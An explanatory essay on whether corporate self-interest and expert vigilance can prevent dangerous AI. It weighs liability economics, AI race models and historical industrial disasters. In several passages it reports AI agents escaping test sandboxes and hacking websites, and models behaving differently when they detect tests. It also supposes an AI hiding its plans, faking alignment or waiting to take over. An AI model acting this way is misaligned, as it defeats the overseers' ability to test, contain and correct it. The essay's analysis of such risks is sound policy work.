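# Market incentives and expert vigilance as safeguards against dangerous AI, tested against industrial disasters

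## The argument and the reply in outline

Researchers, executives and governments disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm and whether existing safeguards would prevent it. A common reassurance is that no company would release a product that could ruin it, and that engineers would notice if a product were that dangerous. Critics reply that the same reasoning would rule out leaded gasoline, which companies sold for decades while it poisoned people. The reassurance therefore doesn't always hold, but it might still hold most of the time, since companies do catch many dangerous products before they hurt anyone. The open question is when it holds, and whether AI is one of those cases.

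Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argues this way. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that in September 2026 he wanted AI development to go as fast as possible and promised that his company would "never ever" ship unsafe products. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the podcast host Ezra Klein the same month that AI companies unable to control their models should not ship them. Vesti.bg's *Nvidia*, a Bulgarian account of the interview, gives more of his reasoning. Huang argued that no carmaker would put an untested robotaxi on public roads, that a chief executive who thinks a product is unsafe has full power to hold it back, and that the threat of civil and criminal liability under existing law already gives companies a strong reason to do so. He did not leave everything to incentives, though, since he also backed auditors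 and said that a lab with no way to contain its experiments should close.

Critics are just as easy to find. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, cites Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, who got lead poisoning from the substance he insisted was safe. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) draws the same lesson from two airliner crashes, and adds that AI executives have their personal legacies as well as profit at stake in their launches. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues that, given this history, anyone who thinks the market will handle the danger should have to explain why this time is different. That demand seems fair, but commercial flying became extremely safe, so anyone who expects AI to follow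 leaded gasoline rather than airliners should have to explain why too.

### Two arguments that usually travel together

The reassurance combines two separate arguments. The self-interest argument holds that developers will avoid dangerous AI because they would otherwise lose money, their reputation or their lives. The National Memo's opinion column *The Big Whine* puts the financial case bluntly: even a disaster well short of extinction, such as an AI system irreparably damaging a bank's records, would bring many lawsuits against the responsible company and bankrupt it. The vigilance argument holds that competent engineers will notice dangerous AI and fix or stop it before it does serious harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, rely mostly on the vigilance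 argument.

Either claim can fail while the other holds. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer whom If Anyone Builds It mentions alongside Midgley, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Few incentives are stronger than staying alive, but it did not protect him, presumably because he thought the engine was safe enough to stand near. Similarly, a company may be willing to spend almost any amount to avoid a catastrophe, but the money won't help if nobody on the staff can tell that one is coming.

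Even staff who see the danger clearly may carry on. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes developers who expect AI systems to become dangerous at some scale, but who see only a 1 percent chance that their current model is dangerous. They value the future of humanity less than ten times as much as their careers. To them, a 1 percent risk to that future is therefore worth less than a tenth of a career. They would lose more than that by calling off the project, so they go ahead. If they also believe that somebody else will run a similar system anyway, they see even less benefit in holding back.

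OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has conceded a milder version of the problem. Its paper *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* grants that safe products are generally in a company's interest, since people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. But it argues that companies racing to build similar products can each feel pressure to release theirs sooner, with less safety work. The market then encourages the risks it was supposed to restrain, even when nobody has overlooked them.

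In practice the two safeguards reinforce each other. A company afraid of ruin will hire people to look for trouble, and an engineer who goes public with a warning makes the trouble more expensive to ignore. But both are needed, because someone has to know about the danger, and someone with the power to stop the work has to want to stop it. If a company knew about the danger and sold the product anyway, the disaster is evidence against relying on self-interest, but not much evidence against engineers' ability to spot hazards. If nobody knew, it is evidence mainly against that ability.

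### Proving too much

Critics who answer with leaded gasoline are saying that the reassurance "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either. The Bigfoot version is a parody argument, which is built to have the same form as the argument under attack but reach a plainly false conclusion.

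In the gasoline parody, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that no company ever sold leaded gasoline, because a company that sold a poison would face ruin and its chemists would notice that the product was poisonous.

A parody like this shows that an argument is flawed without identifying the flaw, and it works only if the two arguments are parallel. In *The Ontological Argument and the Devil*, the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa defends the ontological argument for God's existence by denying that its parodies are parallel to it. An optimist about AI can similarly point to a difference between a language model and a fuel additive that makes the reasoning sound for AI but not for the additive. Whether such a difference exists is a factual question, so it helps to know what AI companies are building.

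### What frontier AI is

"Frontier AI" means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. General-purpose models can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions, whereas older systems did one job each. Developers train these models rather than writing them line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the training process in stages.

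A model's core is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people want and penalising ones they don't. Finally, they connect it to other software, including filters meant to block harmful requests, and put it to use.

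This matters for the vigilance argument. Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to the instructions that cause it, but trained models have no such instructions to read. Researchers still understand their inner workings poorly, and the models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted.

According to Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, an ability its developers had not set out to give it. Anthropic noticed, judged the model too dangerous for public release, and shared it with chosen partners who could repair the flaws. That looks like a success for both halves of the optimistic argument, since the engineers caught the danger and the company passed up a launch. The success was only partial, because unauthorised users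 later got access to the model.

Before release, developers measure what their models can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards. An optimist would expect these tests to catch most problems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. One reason, peculiar to AI, is that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do.

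Models also increasingly work as agents. An agent is a model equipped with software that lets it plan, use tools and carry out a task on a computer with limited supervision. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone has looked. The risk begins before release, because companies run agents on their own machines while training and testing them. The Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* reported in September 2026 that in recent months agents from leading labs had escaped their sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain them, and hacked into external websites. "Don't ship the product" doesn't help against such accidents, so Huang's harsher condition applies, that a lab unable to contain its experiments should close.

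### Misuse and loss of control

People worry about two different things when they call a model dangerous. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as running scams, breaking into computers or getting help with a biological weapon. The model may be working as its makers intended. The worry about Mythos was mainly about misuse.

Loss of control concerns the AI system itself, and official definitions of it vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, has a broader definition that covers the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. If an agent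 escaped a test environment for an afternoon before staff shut it down, the incident would not meet the stricter definition, because people regained control. It would come much closer to the European one, because nobody was reliably steering the agent that afternoon.

### Where things stood in December 2026

AI was advancing so quickly that a year-old description of it was badly out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The report's judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control may also be out of date, because it predates Mythos and the sandbox escapes.

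In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, saying that AI companies were rushing ahead at the expense of proper security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CBS News that there was a warning sign and a need to slow down. OpenAI temporarily paused training its most advanced models. Both companies asked for regulation and independent testing, while President Trump dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a hoax. Experts and analysts who spoke to the Associated Press suspected the companies of seeking public favour and trying to write their own rules. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, which is a strong argument that they are sincere but doesn't settle whether a sincere executive will stop development.

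### The four disasters

Critics of the optimistic argument often cite the same few cases. From the 1920s, companies sold gasoline containing lead, a known poison, which polluted the air for decades. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had withheld information from regulators about a flaw in the plane's automatic controls. In 2008, banks that had put large sums into investments built from risky American home loans lost so much money that several collapsed and governments had to rescue others.

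These cases differ in important ways, although they all look like stories of greed and carelessness. Lead harmed people who had never bought the product, while the banks seriously damaged themselves. Smoking took decades to kill, but a crash is over in minutes and investigators can usually find out why it happened. AI differs from all of them in at least one visible way. Kayser-Bril points out that cigarette companies cast doubt on a danger already showing up in the evidence, whereas AI companies fill the news with dangers that have not happened yet.

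A useful way to compare frontier AI with older technologies is by feedback structure, meaning how, when and to whom the results of a mistake return. This depends on who gets hurt, how soon the harm shows, whether anyone can trace it to its source, whether people survive the first serious failure well enough to learn from it, and how well tests predict real use. If frontier AI resembles the airliner on these points, an optimist can accept all the facts about gasoline and still expect companies to catch their mistakes in time. If it resembles gasoline, good intentions and clever engineers may not be enough. The question is whether the four disasters share a feedback structure that frontier AI also has.

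## Why a company's self-interest is supposed to keep AI safe

Before anyone can decide whether leaded gasoline refutes the self-interest argument, they need to know which step of it they think fails. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI would cost its maker dearly.
2. The maker knows this.
3. The cost is greater than anything the maker would gain by going ahead.
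4. So the maker will hold back.

The argument from self-interest applies to other industries as well as AI, which is why critics find it so easy to parody. Alan Greenspan, who ran the US Federal Reserve until 2006, trusted self-interest to keep banks from ruining themselves, and admitted to Congress in 2008 that this had been a mistake.

### The best case for each premise

Customers avoid unreliable products even when no law requires reliability. AI models tend to "hallucinate", or present made-up claims as fact. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that this slows their adoption in high-stakes work such as the core business of banks. A company that fixed the problem would win many customers, so nobody has to order AI companies to work on it.

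Lawsuits add to the cost. Software companies have mostly escaped them, and the policy writer Dean Ball explains why in *How Should AI Liability Work?*. Users sign contracts that disclaim all liability, lawyers struggle to define careful programming, and it is hard to prove that something intangible caused a physical injury. But no law exempts software in general, and Ball thinks the protection is weakening. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its iPhone battery software. Snap failed to escape liability in federal court for a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, which led to serious car crashes. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has faced a suit over the suicide of a Florida boy. Ball worries that such suits could stifle the industry, and he thinks AI developers underestimate the risk of being sued.

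An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it and their children, so they have a reason to prevent this even if no court would punish them. They couldn't escape the harm the way a factory owner can avoid smoke by living upwind.

Optimists can quote AI executives to show that the people in charge are at least aware of the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the same remarks as evidence of recklessness.

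The premise that a disaster would cost a company more than it gains from releasing a dangerous model looks strongest when the company could release the model later instead. A six-month delay costs six months of sales and perhaps some customers, whereas bankruptcy costs every future sale, so few launches are worth that risk.

This is a good argument about a wide range of accidents. It starts to go wrong when the harm gets very large.

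### Harm too big to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or firm is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is held liable for. According to Shavell (2005), people whose assets would cover any harm they might cause have an incentive to take up a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm, and then to take the right amount of care. People with too few assets take up the activity too often and tend to take too little care, because others would bear part of the loss.

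Suppose a firm is worth $800 billion, and its AI has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. For $20 billion a year, the firm could cut that chance to 0.5 percent. Half a percent of $5 trillion is $25 billion, so the precaution is worth more to society than it costs. But the firm can't lose more than $800 billion, and half a percent of that is $4 billion, so it doesn't spend the $20 billion.

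In this example, the disaster would destroy the firm and the firm knows it, so the first two premises hold about as well as they could. But ruin would cost the firm the same amount whether the harm came to $800 billion or $50 trillion. The firm would have to be worth $4 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

The result depends on the numbers. The firm would buy the same precaution if it cost $3 billion. And if a single payment of $20 billion lowered the risk permanently, it would pay for itself in about five years. So a judgment-proof company will still take cheap precautions, but it may not take expensive ones.

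Real managers may do worse than the firm in the example, which at least counts the $800 billion. Ball argues that liability only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of spending money to prevent them.

Trout checked whether actual AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe, using a liability of $20 billion, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many of the startups plausibly couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors, provided the investors didn't panic. The result surprised Trout, who had argued in earlier work that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem and now thinks that other problems matter more.

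This is reassuring about $20 billion accidents, but the firm in the example could also pay $20 billion without much difficulty and would still turn down the precaution. There is little judgment-proofness among the big developers only for harms that are small compared with the developers.

Trout also plays the problem down because of a gut feeling that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders than on the size of the potential bill. AI companies also share a reputation. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would hurt careful companies along with the careless one, so each company has too little reason to prevent it. That weakens the appeal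 to reputation in the first premise.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the AI companies own together. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect its customers and demand precautions. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. A $5 trillion disaster would also far exceed what insurance can cover.

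### Charging companies for near misses

Another approach is to make companies pay before the catastrophe, while they still have money and courts still exist. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system growing more powerful so quickly that nobody can stop it.) Hanson expects many smaller incidents for every such disaster. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or seize control of something but lack the ability to do lasting damage. He would make the AI's owners pay for these incidents, with larger payments for those that came closer to disaster.

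The liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way. Courts would also add punitive damages on top of compensation to make up for harms that escape punishment. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, makes a similar proposal on the grounds that nobody could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe.

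In the $5 trillion example, the firm ignores $4.2 trillion of the harm because it could never pay it. Suppose there are a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, or about one a year, and courts charge the firm $42 billion for each near miss. Suppose also that the precaution halves the number of near misses along with the risk of catastrophe. The firm then saves $21 billion a year in damages on top of the original $4 billion. The total of $25 billion equals the precaution's yearly value to society, so the firm buys it.

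One objection is that nobody can sue over a near miss, because it harmed nobody. Hanson has clarified that he means incidents in which an AI causes a real but limited injury that its owner had a duty to prevent, and in which one of several warning signs is present. This answers the objection, but it means that an AI could escape from its test environment without costing its owner anything, as long as it hurt nobody.

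A more serious worry is that the worst disasters might come with few near misses. An AI system capable of taking over might also be capable of waiting until it was likely to succeed. If the example had only five near misses per catastrophe, courts would need to charge $840 billion for each near miss. That is more than the firm is worth, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing incidents without reducing the danger behind them, for example by training a model out of clumsy deception but not skilful deception. Supporters reply that courts should impose the largest damages for incidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe. That sounds right in principle, but it's hard to imagine a jury estimating how much preventing a given incident would reduce the risk of catastrophe. American law would also have to change,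 since it generally requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages. Still, the proposal would probably be better than waiting for a catastrophe and then suing.

### The developers would die too

Developers can't escape extinction by declaring bankruptcy, but the judgment-proof problem still applies because their own lives are also a limited stake. A developer's death is the same personal loss whether or not eight billion other people die too.

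Writing for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who stands to gain from risking it will take more risk than is good for everyone. As a small-scale example, she imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. This person believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and minds about it, but one legal case adds very little to the problem and choosing the AI saves $9,900. Grace adds that the danger may arrive decades after the person has enjoyed the benefits.

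In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have to explain why anyone would build AI so deadly. They start with the race between companies. A researcher who believes that OpenAI will destroy the world, and that Google will do it if OpenAI shuts down, would give up a huge salary by quitting and save nobody. Elon Musk made a similar case in June 2025, saying that AI development was happening with or without him and that he'd "rather be a participant". But Yudkowsky and Soares think people give this explanation too much weight.

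They put more weight on ordinary human failings, starting with habit. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail within fifty years, while AI researchers keep working despite giving double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Anaesthetists once got used to needless risk in the same way. For more than two decades they accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's, apparently because it looked good by the standards of medicine.

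Optimism is another failing, and the industry selects for it, because people who overrate their chances are more likely to found a company. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody who understood how hard it is to control a superintelligence founded an AI company. They also suspect that some executives only half believe their own warnings, and can repeat the argument that AI could cause human extinction without picturing their friends' children dead. A few people in the field don't seem to consider extinction a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that AI companies use, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity.

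Yudkowsky and Soares admit that these are guesses about what other people think, and more charitable ones are possible. An executive who puts the risk at 10 percent might sincerely believe that a rival would raise it to 20 percent. But half-belief, if it's common, is a problem for the second premise. An executive can "know" that AI might kill everyone, in the sense of agreeing to it in an interview, and still not weigh it when setting a launch date.

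### Racing when everyone would lose

Competition weakens a developer's incentive to stop, even if its leaders fully believe in the danger and badly want to live. Suppose two firms are building advanced AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent. If one firm withdraws, it gives up all its profits, but the total risk falls only to 10 percent, so its leaders still face more than half of the original danger.

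Nine percentage points is a big reduction in anyone's chance of dying, though, and a sensible person might well quit to get it. The case for quitting gets weaker as more firms join. With six firms the total risk is about 47 percent, and one withdrawal lowers it only to 41 percent. If only the first firm to succeed matters, withdrawing doesn't reduce the risk at all unless the firm that quits was more dangerous than the one that wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result formally, showing that a catastrophe that hits everyone equally cancels out of each competitor's decision about whether to race.

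*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses this kind of race in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth an enormous amount. Spending on safety makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. Doom hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

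They find that dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make doom more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI would leave them worse off on average. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

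Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs it 1,000, and whoever gets to AGI first has a 20 percent chance of causing one. A firm with no rivals would lose by building AGI, since it would gain 80 on average and lose 200, for a total of −120. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out is worth −200, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 40 − 200, or −160. Both firms therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

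So the third premise can be true and the conclusion still false. In this example, the expected cost of catastrophe is greater than the expected gain from winning. But a firm deciding whether to race compares its gain with only the part of that cost it could prevent by quitting, and here it couldn't prevent any.

The same numbers also give some reason for hope, as either firm would stop if it were sure the other would, since 0 is better than −120. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that this is true of the AI race generally. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in a "stag hunt", each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other will. On the essay's assumptions, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If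 doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range.

An agreement to stop could therefore last without anyone wanting to break it, if each side could check on the other. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are also hopeful about commitments, because if one firm could convincingly promise to go slower, its rivals should slow down too. They suggest that this pressure might explain why executives who are racing also ask for regulation. But self-interest was supposed to keep AI safe without promises, inspections or regulation.

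In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. Gan takes the starting risk of 75 percent from another group's scenario, so the results aren't forecasts. If all three labs slow to the pace that would suit them best as a group, the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one lab slows to that pace, the others slow down partway and the risk falls to 57 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would.

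OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company in a race can stop on its own, at least briefly. But a company that does so gives up a lot for a modest reduction in risk. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the extra danger to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each lab counting only its own share of the hazard. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

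### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers more ordinary accidents, like a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. In Tsoy's scenario, one company provides a language model, and several competing firms pay to use it. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe. The firms then bargain with the provider over fees, choose how much safety training to add, and compete for customers. When the model misbehaves, the firm using it suffers fines or a damaged reputation.

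Safety training reduces these accidents, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of imperfect training, and β is how quickly that extra cost falls with more data.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the whole industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Some of that spending doesn't raise the industry's total profit, because it only moves customers between firms, but it still makes products safer. More competition doesn't always mean more safety, however, because it also cuts profits and leaves firms less able to invest.

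The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety than the firms do. It recovers only part of the value of its safety work through fees, so it may spend less than would be best even for the industry's own profits. Frontier AI companies are mostly in the provider's position, so even in this friendlier market, the case for optimism applies mainly to their customers.

Tsoy's results look very different from those of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors because the accidents they model are different. In Tsoy's market, a firm that neglects safety suffers while its rivals benefit. In the race to AGI, neglecting safety gets a firm there sooner, and any catastrophe it causes hurts its rivals just as much. Tsoy also assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its competitors out of business, whereas the race to AGI offers an enormous prize for finishing first. And because Tsoy's model leaves out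 catastrophes, its results can't show that competition would prevent one.

A frontier AI company faces both kinds of incentive. Trout argues that competition will push it to fix hallucinations, which lose it customers, but not to prepare for rare disasters, which lose it no customers until they happen. As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or run them only after release. A company can have good commercial reasons to hurry these tests, even though the dangers are far worse than a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

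## Why competent engineers are supposed to catch dangerous AI

If self-interest doesn't reliably restrain a company, its engineers still might. They test products, find faults and argue with managers, usually without calculating what a catastrophe would cost the shareholders. The vigilance argument relies on them. Its two best-known defenders, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, make different cases for it.

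### Pinker's case

Pinker made the argument in a 2019 essay about people who prophesy technological disaster. He had in mind, among others, stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally. Its makers ask it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town. Or they ask for paper clips, and it makes them out of everything within reach, including people.

Steven Pinker called stories of AI catastrophe self-refuting. He said they require designers who could build an all-powerful machine but were "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it, and a machine that could rewire human brains but not understand what people had meant. If anyone proposed a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer, his advice was not to build it. He thought real AI would develop like other technology, in small steps, with tests before use and constant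 adjustment afterwards. He also pointed out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport had fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed rules and designs.

This is a good answer to the paper clip story. But elsewhere in the essay Pinker insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that's true, a machine could understand what its makers meant without trying to do it, and a test of its understanding wouldn't reveal the problem.

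Some newer scenarios also don't require the engineers to be idiots. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, mocks "AI 2027", a forecast in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The AI first waits until its makers appear to have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend. Pinker finds this far-fetched, but the makers in the scenario do check the AI's alignment and get the wrong answer.

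Pinker has changed his mind about part of this. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most doom scenarios preposterous. But according to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He now worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

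The concession weakens the vigilance argument more than it weakens his doubts about extinction, which also rest on his views about what intelligence is. In 2019 he was counting on developers to test a system properly before trusting it with anything important, and reckless developers might not do that.

### LeCun's case

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that worrying about the safety of advanced AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody ran a turbojet until 1937, so nobody in 1930 could have given a detailed answer, yet engineers eventually made jets safe. LeCun added that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

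In his 2023 interview with TIME, LeCun compared making superintelligent AI safe to making the first transatlantic jet safe. He argued that nobody would have put a thousand people on board without testing it and hoped for the best. Experts made airliners safe through decades of fine-tuning, and most outsiders wouldn't understand an explanation of how they did it. LeCun thought nobody had begun to solve the similar problem for superintelligent AI because nobody had a good design for such a system. He proposed hard-wiring objectives into the AI so that it could not produce an output that violated them, and he expected choosing those objectives to be rather like writing laws for people.

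He had defended the same position in April 2023 in Twitter arguments with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Until somebody had a half-credible design, he wrote, "we are discussing the sex of angels". The worst that could happen, he argued, was that nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

LeCun argued, as one reason for confidence, that people already use corporate law to control entities more capable than any individual. Yudkowsky replied that people don't combine their intelligence well. Garry Kasparov once beat a team of chess players from around the world, led by four grandmasters, and Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. If he was right, we can learn little from companies about controlling something much smarter than a person. The corporate record also isn't very comforting,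 since the East India Company raised armies and took over much of India before anyone brought it under control.

LeCun's remark about not deploying unsafe systems is more fairly read as a claim that people would see the danger and stop than as a claim that advanced AI poses no danger. He can then admit that a badly designed superintelligence would be deadly, but his argument requires somebody to discover the danger in time and companies like Meta to act on it.

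LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems are better than people at solving scientific problems.

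### Four steps from danger to prevention

Both men go rather quickly from the existence of a danger to its prevention. In between, four things have to happen, which together make up the vigilance chain:

1. Someone notices a sign of danger.
2. They read it correctly.
3. The people in charge listen to them.
4. Somebody can stop the work, and does.

Suppose an organisation has a 90 percent chance of success at each of the four steps, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of preventing the harm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. Roughly one danger in three gets through, even though nobody in the organisation is bad at their job. To stop 99 percent of dangers, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.75 percent of the time.

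Technical competence mainly helps an engineer notice the sign and work out what it means. A good reputation may also make others more likely to listen, but it doesn't give the engineer the power to cancel a launch. If the organisation's engineers never missed or misread a sign, the chance of prevention would rise only to 81 percent, because the last two steps would still fail as often as before.

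The steps might not be independent. A well-run company is probably good at all of them, which raises the overall chance of success. That chance still can't exceed 90 percent, because it can't be higher than the chance of success at any single step.

A better reply from optimists is that a company can have more than one chain. If three independent teams each have a 66 percent chance of preventing the harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 percent. This is a good reason to want outside inspectors, but the figure holds only if the teams really are independent. If all three use the same misleading test, they will probably all miss the danger, and if they all report to the same chief executive, that one person can ignore them all.

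Even noticing a danger is hard, because people look for dangers they think are possible. In 2022 language models couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker doubted larger models would overcome such failures, and that GPT-4 then did. A tester who shared Pinker's doubts would have had little reason to check for abilities that seemed years away.

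### How experts get used to danger

The best-known study of experts misreading a danger is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Vaughan showed that the engineers had known about trouble with these rings for years.

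According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eaten into one of the rings. They acknowledged the damage and ran tests, which showed that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal the joint. They also noted that there was a second ring behind it, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they followed a similar process and again decided that the shuttle was safe to fly.

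Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A group departs from its own standard and nothing terrible happens, so the departure becomes the new standard, and the group judges the next problem against that. Each decision looks reasonable given the one before. In 1981, nobody at NASA would have approved the rings in their 1985 state, but NASA came to accept it gradually, through a series of smaller decisions.

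Vaughan's account undermines the vigilance argument more than a story about greedy managers would. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, including elaborate rules for reviewing risks. They were competent, and they had noticed the problem and measured it.

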